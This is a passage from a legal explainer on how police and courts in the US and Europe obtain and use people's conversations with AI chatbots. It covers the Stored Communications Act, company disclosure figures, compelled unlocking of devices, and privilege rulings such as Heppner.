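A California appeal court accepted similar reasoning in July 2024, when it held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act's protections because they could use messages on their social media platforms for their own business purposes. In *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, Pell and Salgado (2024) objected that the decision upset decades of settled understanding. The California Supreme Court then took up the case, so the appeal court's ruling no longer settles the question even in California. Anyone can still use its reasoning to argue that the Act does not cover a chatbot company.

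If an AI company is treated as an electronic communication service, the strict warrant rule for recent content covers only chats in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage on the way to delivery, or a backup copy. Courts have long disagreed about whether an email still qualifies after its recipient has opened it. A chatbot's reply usually reaches the user within seconds, so nearly every saved chat resembles an opened email. If opened emails don't qualify, the warrant rule would hardly ever apply to a chat.

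Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of lawyers who thought that many chatbots probably fit both categories, but accepted that a court could disagree because the definitions are outdated. That is a fair view of coverage. The claim that the Act itself always requires a warrant for chats is weaker, and the Act's text doesn't fully support Pfefferkorn's step from coverage to "get a warrant". In practice, the warrant requirement rests at least as much on *Warshak*, *Chatrie* and company policy.

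If a court held that the Act does not cover AI companies, section 2702 would no longer stop them from volunteering chats to the police. Investigators could also try an ordinary subpoena, leaving the user with only the constitutional argument. But coverage has a drawback for privacy. Pervaiz (2026) explains that the same definitions shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which intelligence agencies can compel American companies to help them monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target.

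A defendant gains little from proving a violation in either case. The Act has no rule that excludes unlawfully obtained evidence, so suppression still depends on the Fourth Amendment and its good-faith exception.

### What the companies require, and how often police ask

OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, and a subpoena, court order or warrant for other data. Google follows the Act's tiers more closely, requiring a subpoena for basic subscriber details, a court order for records such as email headers, and a warrant for messages, documents and photos. Anthropic says only that it requires "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant, although its transparency reports give a search warrant as the example of a demand for content. If the police want data on a business customer's account, Anthropic generally asks them to approach the customer first.

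SpaceXSI, the former xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has the loosest published standard. It requires "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" for any non-public information and sets no separate rule for content. Read literally, this would allow the company to release chats in response to a subpoena, but the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts.

OpenAI also requires each request to "unambiguously identify" the account. Pfefferkorn points out that a reverse warrant for everyone who typed a given prompt would not meet this requirement, and she cites law professor Paul Ohm's argument that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorise reverse searches at all. A company policy cannot override a valid court order, but it can give the company a reason to contest an order. Google's experience suggests that it matters to do so early. After Google began complying with geofence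 warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for each half-year. The table combines OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* figures for 2026 with earlier reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, the latest report Anthropic listed was for the second half of 2025.

| Company and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
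|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content and other data rose about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of its 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but only 146 of its 224 non-content requests. Anthropic supplied data for both of its content requests, which concerned eight accounts, and for seven of its 20 non-content requests. Neither company explains the remaining requests, which could include both refusals and cases where it had no data to give.

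These numbers are very small. Pfefferkorn, writing before the 2026 figures were published, called OpenAI's total "shockingly minuscule" for a company with more than a tenth of the world's population as weekly users. The tables leave out national security demands, which OpenAI may report only as a range (0 to 249 in the second half of 2025). They also leave out every case in which police read the chats on a phone, so they understate how often AI conversations reach investigators.

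Google's figures are less useful for this purpose because they cover government requests to the company as a whole. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* describes what the company may have to disclose from Gmail, YouTube, Google Voice and Blogger, but does not mention Gemini. Google also leaves some accounts out of its count when a request, such as a reverse warrant, describes users by criteria instead of naming them.

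Google's disclosures show how much requests can grow once investigators get used to making them. The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026) reported on an analysis of a decade of transparency reports by Proton, a company that sells privacy services. Proton found that the number of accounts Google disclosed to the US government had risen by 557 percent.

### Disclosure without a warrant

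Section 2702 generally forbids a covered provider to give users' content to anyone, with several exceptions. The provider may disclose content with the user's consent. It may report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It may also give the police content that it found inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime.

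The emergency exception is the one that police can invoke directly. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a provider may disclose content to the government if it believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. No judge is involved, and the provider can refuse. OpenAI asks officers to explain why they have no time to get legal process and how the data would avert the emergency. It disclosed data in one of the ten emergency requests it reported for the second half of 2025.

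A company may also have to decide whether to volunteer a chat that police have not requested. OpenAI faced that decision over the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Child-protection reports are far more common than either kind of emergency disclosure. OpenAI filed 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, or roughly 870 for every government request for content.

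Anthropic's privacy policy has given it broader discretion since July 2026. The company may share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, or to address illegal activity. According to ConductAtlas's comparison of the two versions, the earlier wording covered health, safety and fraud but not harm to property or illegal activity in general. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as adding "clarity" about when the company may share data with third parties.

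A privacy policy cannot override the Act, however. If the Act covers Anthropic, a threat to property alone does not meet the emergency exception for content, so the company would need another exception. It could argue that users consented by accepting the policy, but courts may not accept that as real consent to disclosure, because few people read such clauses.

### Orders that keep the user from knowing

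People usually know when the police seize their laptops. Officers ordinarily leave a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. The owner can then call a lawyer, ask a court to return the property, or object before investigators read privileged files.

A warrant to OpenAI doesn't automatically give the user any of these opportunities, because section 2703 allows the government to obtain content with a warrant without ever notifying the user. OpenAI and Google nevertheless promise to tell users before disclosing their data, and Anthropic promises to notify them too. All three make exceptions for emergencies and for cases where the law forbids notice.

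Under section 2705, a judge may order a provider not to tell a user about a police request if there is reason to believe that doing so would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. The judge decides how long the order lasts. In 2018 the Justice Department subpoenaed Apple for communications data on two Democratic members of Congress, and non-disclosure orders kept the subpoena secret until 2021, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Digital Sneak and Peek* (2026).

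Kris (2026), in *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act*, observes that a customer who is not told about a demand for their data cannot assert legal rights against it, including attorney-client privilege. This is a serious problem for people who ask chatbots about their own legal troubles, even if courts protect few of those conversations. Kris, a former senior Justice Department official, proposes a law that would let customers appoint an independent "data proxy" in advance to act for them.

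There are good reasons for some of these orders, since a suspect who learns of an investigation may warn accomplices or wipe other devices. The chat itself is at less risk, because the provider can preserve a copy before the user finds out. With a local model, the police could in principle copy the laptop covertly under a delayed-notice warrant, but they would have to get to the machine, whereas OpenAI accepts requests through a web portal.

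### What happens to deleted chats

The ordinary 30-day deletion periods give investigators little time. Under section 2703(f), however, a government agency can require a provider to keep a copy of existing records for 90 days, and can extend this for another 90, without going to a judge. If a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation on 1 March, OpenAI would normally erase it by the end of the month. But if the police send a preservation request on 20 March, OpenAI must keep the conversation until mid-June, or mid-September with an extension. The police still need legal process to read it.

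Anthropic received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts, compared with two requests for content. Dincer and Mulvey (2019), in *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account*, objected on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that officers can have someone's private messages copied and held for six months without meeting any standard of suspicion. The objection applies equally to chats. A preservation request covers only the conversations the company holds when the request arrives, not later ones.

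The copyright litigation between the *New York Times* and OpenAI preserved far more data than any police request. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", which by the company's count meant more than 60 billion prompts and replies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026). The court later narrowed the order, ending OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside.

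The plaintiffs also wanted to read some of the logs. On 5 January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, the judge reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest in these chats than in wiretapped phone calls because they had voluntarily disclosed the chats to a company that kept them in the ordinary course of business.

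That reasoning sounds like the third-party doctrine, but the Bloomberg Government article reads too much into the litigation when it treats it as a sign that users should not expect privacy. Stein was deciding what one party to a civil case had to produce to another, almost six months before *Chatrie*, and the sample did not name anyone. The Stored Communications Act also has no exception for civil subpoenas. If it covers ChatGPT, someone suing a user will ordinarily have to demand the chats from the user instead of OpenAI.

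Because of the preservation order, a chat that a user deleted in the summer of 2025 may have remained available to police with a search warrant long after its normal deletion date. The user could not prevent this and might not have known about it.

### Proposed amendments and the European rules

Pell and Salgado would replace the Act's age limits and special cases with a single warrant requirement for all content. Their draft also defines "processing services" in modern terms, improves notice to users and lets courts suppress evidence obtained in violation of specified parts of the statute. These changes would remove most of the doubts about chatbots, but the draft is a proposal by two scholars, not a bill. Congress has struggled to make even simpler changes. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for email of any age, but the Senate never passed the bill. A 2023 House bill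 to limit non-disclosure orders also did not pass the Senate.

The European Union has recently replaced much of its own system. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Under OpenAI's January 2026 policy, Irish police need a judge's authorisation to get data from that company, and police elsewhere generally must go through diplomatic or other government channels, which can take months.

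Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one member state to send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can approve an order for subscriber details, but a judge or court must approve an order for content, which is generally available only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. An American warrant has no such threshold but requires probable cause, whereas a European order must be necessary and proportionate.

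The Regulation also treats secrecy differently. The authority that issues the order must itself inform the person whose data it obtained, though it may delay or omit this to protect an investigation. For many orders seeking content, it must also notify the country where the provider is based, which can refuse the order on grounds such as legal privilege or press freedom. The American Act has no equivalent check by a second government when police in one state seek chats from a company in another.

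European courts will face a similar definitional problem. Apart from communication services and internet infrastructure, the Regulation covers services that store or process data for users only if storage is a "defining component" of what they offer. A chatbot that keeps a searchable history of every conversation probably meets that test, but one that keeps nothing may not. In the second case, the provider would have little data to hand over even if the Regulation applied.

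## Constitutional rulings on personal devices and forced unlocking

When a conversation exists only on someone's laptop or phone, the police have to obtain the device and get past its lock. The Fourth Amendment governs the search. If the device is encrypted and the police can't break in, the Fifth Amendment governs whether a judge can make the owner unlock it. American courts disagree about how much the Fifth Amendment protects the owner.

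### When the police may search a device

Police have long been able to search whatever an arrested person is carrying, such as a wallet or a cigarette packet, without a warrant. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to extend that power to mobile phones. It reasoned that searching a phone typically exposes "far more than the most exhaustive search of a house" (quoted in NACDL's *Compelled Decryption Primer*, 2025). A home computer has at least as much protection, because it stores the same kinds of material and police ordinarily need a warrant to enter the house.

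The warrant requirement has several exceptions. The owner may consent to a search, as the vandalism suspect did when he gave officers his passcode. Officers may also search a phone without a warrant in an emergency, such as a search for a kidnapped child. Courts have generally let border officers search devices without a warrant, although they disagree about how much suspicion a full forensic examination requires. NACDL warns that the government's interest in national security will often outweigh a traveller's privacy at the border.

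People on probation or parole can have much less protection. In November 2021, California Highway Patrol officers stopped Jeremy Payne, a parolee, because his car windows looked too dark. They opened his phone without a warrant and found a video of cash and blue pills, which led them to a house containing fentanyl. In *United States v. Payne* (Tallman, 2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the search because every California parolee must accept searches of any property under their control, at any time and without cause. The court had already held that *Riley* does not apply to parole searches. The same parole condition would cover a history of conversations with a local model.

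For everyone else, the third-party doctrine doesn't apply to a local history, so the user doesn't need to rely on *Chatrie*. The police need a warrant to search the files, but if they have probable cause to believe that a laptop contains evidence of a fraud, a judge can authorize them to search it for that evidence, including in the folder where a chat program saves its sessions. The owner can still object that the warrant described the device or the files too loosely.

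Police with a warrant may not need the owner's help to unlock a device. Commercial forensic tools such as Cellebrite and GrayKey can open many locked phones, and NACDL thinks the police can probably break into a device in most circumstances. It therefore advises defence lawyers to argue that an order to unlock it is unnecessary. The dispute over forced unlocking matters most for devices that resist these tools, which may well include a fully encrypted laptop with a long password.

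### What the right against self-incrimination covers

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination covers only communications that are compelled, incriminating and testimonial. In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the Supreme Court gave private papers broad protection from forced disclosure, but it later abandoned most of that approach.

The decisive case was *Fisher v. United States* (1976), in which tax investigators demanded papers that accountants had prepared and the taxpayers had given to their lawyers. The Court held that the contents were not compelled testimony, because nobody had forced anyone to write them. The same reasoning applies to prompts that a user types freely. *Fisher* left open whether something as personal as a diary might be protected, although lower courts have mostly concluded that it is not.

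*Fisher* also established the act-of-production doctrine, under which handing over a document can itself be testimonial. Two later cases mark out when it is.

In *Doe v. United States* (1988), the government made a suspect sign forms allowing foreign banks to disclose records of any accounts he might have. The forms did not state that he had any. The Court held that signing them was not testimonial, because his signature did not confirm whether an account existed or who controlled it, and investigators still had to find the evidence themselves.

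In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), Hubbell, who had been promised immunity, produced 13,120 pages in response to a subpoena for 11 broad categories of documents. The Court held that producing them was testimonial because he had to use "the contents of his own mind" to decide which papers fitted the descriptions. It compared his task to telling an investigator the combination to a safe, rather than surrendering the key to a strongbox.

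A subpoena ordering a suspect to produce "every conversation with an AI model about the fire" would resemble the one in *Hubbell*. The suspect would have to remember the conversations, find them and in effect confirm that they took place. If the police seize the laptop under a warrant and search it themselves, the suspect communicates nothing. A lock complicates this because the police may need the suspect's help to open it.

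### Passcodes and the foregone conclusion

Courts generally accept that telling the police a passcode is testimonial, since the code exists in the person's mind. They disagree mainly about the foregone-conclusion exception. In *Fisher*, the government already knew that the tax papers existed and who had them, so the Court reasoned that producing them added "little or nothing to the sum total" of what the government knew. With a locked device, it is unclear whether the government must already know about the files or only that the suspect knows the passcode.

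In a 2012 case, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, required prosecutors to know about the files before they could force a suspect to decrypt them. According to the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?*, a man had refused to decrypt his laptop and five external hard drives for a grand jury, and a judge had held him in contempt. The appeals court reversed because prosecutors could not show with "reasonable particularity" that the encrypted parts of the drives held any files, or that he could open them. Prosecutors had offered not to use the act of decryption against him, but they wanted to use whatever it revealed. The court held that this offer gave him too little protection.

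The government can sometimes meet that test. In *United States v. Apple MacPro Computer* (2017), the Third Circuit allowed an order to decrypt after a relative said the defendant had opened child sexual abuse images on the device. The defendant still refused and spent more than four years in custody for contempt before the same court held in 2020 that federal law limited such confinement to 18 months.

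Other judges ask only whether the defendant knows the passcode. In *United States v. Spencer* (2018), a federal trial judge in California required clear and convincing evidence that the defendant could unlock his devices, but did not require the government to identify any files on them. Proving that someone can unlock a device is usually much easier than identifying the files on it, especially if the police took a phone from its owner's pocket.

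State supreme courts have divided too. The table draws mainly on NACDL's case list.

| State and case | Could the court order the suspect to unlock the device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, *Davis* (2019) | No | The exception can never apply to a password, because it comes from the person's mind |
| Massachusetts, *Jones* (2019) | Yes | The exception applies if prosecutors prove that the suspect knows the passcode |
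| Indiana, *Seo* (2020) | No | The state did not already know what unlocking the phone would reveal |
| New Jersey, *Andrews* (2020) | Yes | The exception applies to the passcode |
| Oregon, *Pittman* (2021) | Only on conditions | The state must already know what the act would communicate, and cannot use the act as evidence |
| Utah, *Valdez* (2023) | No, if the suspect must state the code | Stating a code is ordinary testimony, so the exception does not apply |
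| Illinois, *Sneed* (2023) | Yes | The exception applies to the passcode |

The Indiana court reasoned that surrendering an unlocked phone communicates at least that the suspect knows the password, that there are files on the phone, and that the suspect possessed them (quoted in Techdirt's *Indiana Supreme Court Says Compelled Decryption Of Smartphones Violates The Fifth Amendment*, 2020). Prosecutors must already know all this to use the exception. New Jersey's court agreed that disclosing a passcode is testimonial, but it focused on the code itself when applying the exception. EPIC's *New Jersey Supreme Court Finds Passcode Disclosure Testimonial, But Allows Compelled Decryption* (2020) explains that it was enough for the police to have a valid warrant and know whose phone it was. The court stressed that the search was narrow and that it was not allowing a "fishing expedition".

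New Jersey's approach more accurately describes what typing a passcode communicates. Someone can unlock a borrowed laptop without knowing what files are on it, and a warrant already limits what the police may look for. Indiana's approach better preserves the protection in *Hubbell*, because one short code can give the government far more than the 13,120 pages Hubbell produced. Under New Jersey's approach, the Fifth Amendment would rarely help anyone who obviously owns the device.

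Utah's distinction offers a way to avoid part of this disagreement. *Fisher* concerned an act that implicitly communicated something, whereas a person who tells an officer the code is answering a question. Entering the code without revealing it is closer to an act of production, and the Utah court did not rule on that situation. Criminal Legal News reported that the court also found it unconstitutional to tell the jury that the defendant had refused to disclose his passcode.

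The Supreme Court has not settled these questions. In a brief urging the Court to hear Sneed's case, the digital-rights group EFF (2023) argued that lower courts were divided on both whether the exception applies to passcodes and how to apply it. NACDL points out that the Supreme Court has applied the exception only to paper business documents.

The choice of test could decide whether police read a conversation with a local model. If the test is about files, prosecutors need independent evidence that the conversation is on the laptop. A witness who saw it on the screen might be enough. A record that the suspect downloaded a model probably would not be, since it doesn't show what they asked or whether the program saved the conversation. If the test is about the passcode, prosecutors don't need to know anything about the conversation beyond what justified the warrant.

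### Fingerprints and faces

Police can take a suspect's fingerprints or blood, or put them in a line-up, without violating the Fifth Amendment, because none of these requires the suspect to disclose what they know. Unlocking a phone with a finger is also a physical act, but it shows that the person can open the phone.

After Payne refused to give his passcode and denied that the phone was his, an officer grabbed his thumb and used it to unlock the phone. Tallman held that the unlocking was not testimonial because it required no mental effort from Payne and would have worked even if he had been unconscious. Payne argued that a thumbprint should have the same protection as a passcode because both unlock the phone. Tallman rejected this because the test is whether the suspect must disclose the contents of their mind.

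Nine months later, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled for Peter Schwartz, who had attacked police officers at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. After three passwords that Schwartz suggested had failed, an FBI agent got him to open the phone with his thumb. Judge Millett (2025), in *United States v. Brown*, held that unlocking the phone was testimonial because, by obeying an order to open it, Schwartz disclosed that he controlled it and knew which finger would unlock it. She compared this to a lie-detector test, where a racing heart is a physical response but reveals a thought.

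The two decisions conflict less than the Federalist Society article suggests in describing them as opposites. Tallman warned that the result might have been different if the officer had made Payne choose the finger himself, and Millett wrote "That is this case." On that reading, officers may press a suspect's finger to the sensor but may not order the suspect to unlock the phone. Holding a phone up to someone's face would probably be permitted too, because the suspect chooses nothing.

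The judges' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. Millett also relied on the fact that opening a phone immediately shows that the person has access to it and control over it. That is equally true when an officer moves the person's thumb. Tallman thought this reasoning confused what is incriminating with what is testimonial, and noted that a phone can accept more than one person's fingerprint.

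Some later rulings have followed *Brown*. The Army Court of Criminal Appeals called it persuasive in March 2025, although that decision rested mainly on military rules. In June 2025, a New York court also treated a compelled biometric unlock as testimonial, in *People v. Manganiello*. Minnesota's Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in 2018. *Compelling a Thumbprint to Unlock Phone Violated Fifth Amendment*, written for officers by Wallentine, a former police chief, advises them to consult a local prosecutor before compelling anyone to open a device.

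*Brown* also shows that a Fifth Amendment claim can help a defendant more than the Fourth Amendment claims discussed earlier. The court barred the prosecution from using the messages found on the phone. The government argued that it would have found them anyway under a second warrant, but its application for that warrant relied on the messages and the thumbprint. The government also asked the court to extend the good-faith exception to the Fifth Amendment. Millett found that the agent had not acted in good faith, since the warrant itself barred agents from demanding that Schwartz identify the right finger. She left open whether the exception could ever apply to a Fifth Amendment violation. The trial court never decided whether the error undermined any of Schwartz's convictions, because President Trump pardoned him first.

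The essay *Opening Pandora's Phone* objects that, under decisions like *Payne*, a passcode of 1-1-1-1 receives more constitutional protection than a sophisticated face scan. It urges the Supreme Court to adopt Justice Thomas's suggestion in *Hubbell* that the Fifth Amendment may forbid the government from compelling any incriminating evidence, not only testimony. Only Justice Scalia joined Thomas's opinion in that 2000 case. Adopting his reading would protect both passcodes and fingerprints, but it would also call into doubt decades of rulings on evidence such as blood samples.

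For now, in most American courts, a user who relies on a password has a stronger claim against forced unlocking than one who relies on a fingerprint. Many devices require the password after a restart, so a fingerprint may not unlock a laptop that was switched off when the police found it.

### Why a warrant to the AI company raises no Fifth Amendment claim

None of these arguments helps someone whose conversation the police get from OpenAI. A warrant to the company does not compel the user to do anything, because the company finds the records, hands them over and, if necessary, confirms they are genuine. In *Fisher*, the Court likewise held that a demand addressed to the taxpayers' lawyers did not compel the taxpayers to testify.

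The company has no claim of its own either, since corporations do not have the right against self-incrimination. Even if investigators needed the user's consent to get the records, *Doe* suggests that a court could order the user to sign a form covering any AI accounts they might have, as long as it did not make them admit to having one.

The Fifth Amendment becomes relevant again only if the police want the user to reveal a ChatGPT password, which they rarely need.

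### Europe allows more compulsion

Several European countries make it a crime to withhold a decryption key. In *Minteh v. France* (2026), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected a challenge to France's law. The Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to silence as part of a fair trial.

In November 2017, French police stopped Lamin Minteh for driving without a seatbelt. They found €6,680 in cash with traces of drugs on the notes, a block of cannabis resin and a phone, and later found three more phones at his home. His lawyer did not attend the police interview. Officers asked for the passcodes and warned him that refusing was a separate offence, but he remained silent. The police never got into the phones, but a court convicted him of drug offences and of refusing to disclose the codes, and he received four years in prison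 after an appeal.

French law punishes refusal to hand over a decryption key with up to three years in prison and a fine of €270,000. It applies when the person refusing knows the key and the authorities suspect that someone used the encrypted device to prepare, facilitate or commit an offence. France's highest criminal court has since clarified that a phone's passcode counts as a key only if it decrypts data.

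The European Court accepted that the threat of prosecution had put Minteh under compulsion, but it declared the complaint "manifestly ill-founded". It relied on *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), under which the right against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood or fingerprints. The judges reasoned that the police wanted the data on the phones, not the codes themselves. The data already existed, and the police had the phones and could have opened them with forensic tools. The Court did not decide whether the French law adequately protects privacy, because Minteh had not properly raised that point in the French courts.

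Legal scholar Javier Escobar Veas argues in *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Court confused what the police ultimately wanted with what they demanded. The police demanded a code from Minteh's memory, and his knowing it would have been evidence that he controlled the phones. *Fisher* and *Hubbell* make that distinction central in American law, but the European judges largely passed over it.

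Escobar Veas also objects that nobody had proved the police could have opened these particular phones. If the right depends on what forensic tools can do, people lose protection as the tools improve. This part of the Court's reasoning could favour the owner of an encrypted laptop, who might show that no tool can break the encryption. The Court's other point, that the police already had the device and the data was already on it, would still favour the government.

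Anna Pivaty notes in *The Right to Silence in the Age of Smartphones*, written for Fair Trials, which intervened in the case, that a suspect may have forgotten the password or never known it, and that the Court gave little guidance on who must prove this. The judges held that the right did not apply to the data, so they did not need to consider whether the compulsion had destroyed the essence of the right. Pivaty mistakenly reads the decision as resting on the fairness of the proceedings as a whole.

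The United Kingdom has a similar law. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the authorities can, usually with a judge's permission, serve a notice requiring someone to decrypt data or disclose the key. Knowingly failing to comply carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. The Act partly addresses Pivaty's concern by requiring the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused had the key, if the accused produces enough evidence to raise a real question about whether they did.

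According to a study that Fair Trials submitted to the European Court, courts in Belgium and in England and Wales have found such duties compatible with the right against self-incrimination. The study groups the Netherlands with them, but Pivaty writes that the Dutch Supreme Court protects a memorised passcode while allowing police to compel a fingerprint. European practice therefore varies more than *Minteh* alone might suggest.

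European law also restricts the search itself. In a 2024 case from Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that police access to a phone's data must be proportionate and, except in justified emergencies, needs prior approval from a judge or an independent body. This resembles *Riley*, although EU countries need not require probable cause. Europeans can therefore have protection comparable to Americans' against a phone search, but much less against an order to help police carry it out.

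### One conversation in four places

Suppose the owner of a failing restaurant asks an AI system how to start a kitchen fire that will look accidental. The restaurant burns down a week later, and investigators have probable cause to suspect her. Her question is the same in each row of the table, and American law applies unless otherwise noted.

| Where the conversation is | Who receives the warrant? | Does she learn of it? | What can the authorities compel? |
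|---|---|---|---|
| (a) In a hosted account | The AI company | Perhaps not for months, if a judge orders the company to keep it secret | The company must disclose what it holds; she has to do nothing |
| (b) In a hosted account and on her phone | The company, or officers who search her and take the phone | Usually at once if they take the phone; perhaps not if they ask the company | The company's copy; possibly her fingerprint or passcode, depending on the court |
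| (c) In a saved history on her encrypted laptop | Officers who search her home | Ordinarily at once, because they leave a copy of the warrant | The laptop; her password only in some courts; refusal can be a crime in France or the UK |
| (d) On her laptop, with no saved history | Officers who search her home | Ordinarily at once | The laptop and perhaps her password, but not her account of what she typed |

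In (a), her best protection is the warrant requirement, since the company can't invoke her right to silence for her.

In (b), the conversation is also on her phone, so the police can seek it there or from the company. She might keep the phone's copy out of the trial with a Fifth Amendment argument about her thumbprint, but prosecutors could still use the company's copy if they obtained it independently. If they learned of the account only by unlocking the phone, she could argue that the company's copy was a product of the same violation.

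The law makes the most difference in (c). The police may have the laptop, and the file may contain the whole conversation with dates and times, but they may be unable to read it. In Illinois or New Jersey, a judge could probably order her to unlock the laptop once prosecutors showed that she knew the password. In Indiana, prosecutors would also have to show what they already knew about the files. In France, if there were grounds to suspect that she had used the laptop in connection with the fire, a prosecutor could charge her with refusing to unlock it even if nobody ever opened it, as happened to Minteh.

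In (d), unlocking the laptop might reveal that she had installed a model but not what she asked it. The police can look for traces in the laptop's memory or elsewhere on the disk. If they find none, the conversation exists only in her own memory, and forcing her to describe it would clearly compel testimony. Even the reasoning in *Minteh* would not help the authorities, because no data would exist independently of her will.

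Her legal position would be very different if she had saved the conversation and then wiped it when the police arrived. Federal prosecutors have charged Samuel Tunick, an Atlanta man, with destroying property to prevent its seizure, according to SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026). They allege that he gave border agents a "duress" passcode that erased his phone instead of unlocking it. Tunick is fighting the charge, and his lawyers argue that the seizure was unlawful. The right against self-incrimination may let a suspect withhold a passcode, but it doesn't let them destroy the evidence on the device.

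## Trial-court rulings on whether AI conversations are privileged

A warrant lets police search a suspect's files, but it does not entitle prosecutors to use his confidential correspondence with his lawyer. A defendant whose AI conversations are open to investigators may therefore argue that they are privileged. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan rejected that argument in what he believed was the first U.S. ruling on the question. Other judges have protected AI conversations, but in civil cases, mostly for people without lawyers, and as work product rather than under attorney-client privilege.

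### *United States v. Heppner*

In October 2025 a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him the next month, they searched his home and took about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, so they did not need to get the conversations from Anthropic. Heppner had used Claude earlier that year, after he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of the investigation. He already had lawyers, but he used Claude without their suggesting it to prepare reports on the charges he expected and how he might answer them. He later shared the reports with his lawyers.

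In *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant's lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged, and prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge ruled. Judge Rakoff (2026) applied the usual three requirements for privilege: the communication must be between client and lawyer, be confidential, and be made to obtain or provide legal advice. He held that the documents failed at least two of these and perhaps all three.

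The absence of a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim, because Claude is not an attorney and a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers is not privileged. Rakoff also considered the argument that typing into Claude is more like using a word processor than talking to someone. He thought this weakened Heppner's case, because using a word processor isn't privileged in itself and recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship".

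Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, relying heavily on Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the version he cited, the company collected prompts and replies, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.

Rakoff found the purpose of the conversations a closer call, since Heppner's lawyers maintained that Heppner had used Claude to talk to them. He held that the test was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude. He noted that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer. That reply is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted months earlier, but the ruling did not depend on it.

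Rakoff added that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. Under *United States v. Kovel* (1961), privilege can extend to a professional, such as an accountant, who helps a lawyer advise a client. Claude might arguably have filled that role, but Rakoff did not have to decide that question.

A footnote may affect more people than the main ruling. Heppner's lawyers had said that some of his prompts contained information they had given him. Rakoff answered that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On that view, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot loses protection for the advice in it. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, a June 2026 task force report from the New York City Bar Association, says courts sometimes extend such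 a waiver to everything the client and lawyer said on the same subject.

The work-product claim also failed. Rakoff followed decisions of the Second Circuit, the appeals court above his own, that protect material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". Heppner's lawyers conceded that he had acted on his own, and that the reports had affected their strategy but had not reflected it when he wrote them.

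Heppner also cited a federal rule that shields documents a defendant makes while preparing his defence. Rakoff replied that the rule limits only what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, and that the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant whose validity Heppner did not challenge. The rule might have protected the same documents if prosecutors had needed to obtain them from him through discovery.

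### *Warner v. Gilbarco* and the later civil cases

Rakoff announced his decision on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. Also on 10 February, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the AI conversations of Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in an employment discrimination suit against Gilbarco. Gilbarco had demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

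In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, Patti (2026) refused to order Warner, who was representing herself, to disclose her ChatGPT material. The federal rule for civil cases protects material that a party "or its representative" prepares for litigation, known as work product, so it covers people who act as their own lawyers. Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti disagreed, writing that AI programs "are tools, not persons" and that a party waives the protection only by disclosing work product to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

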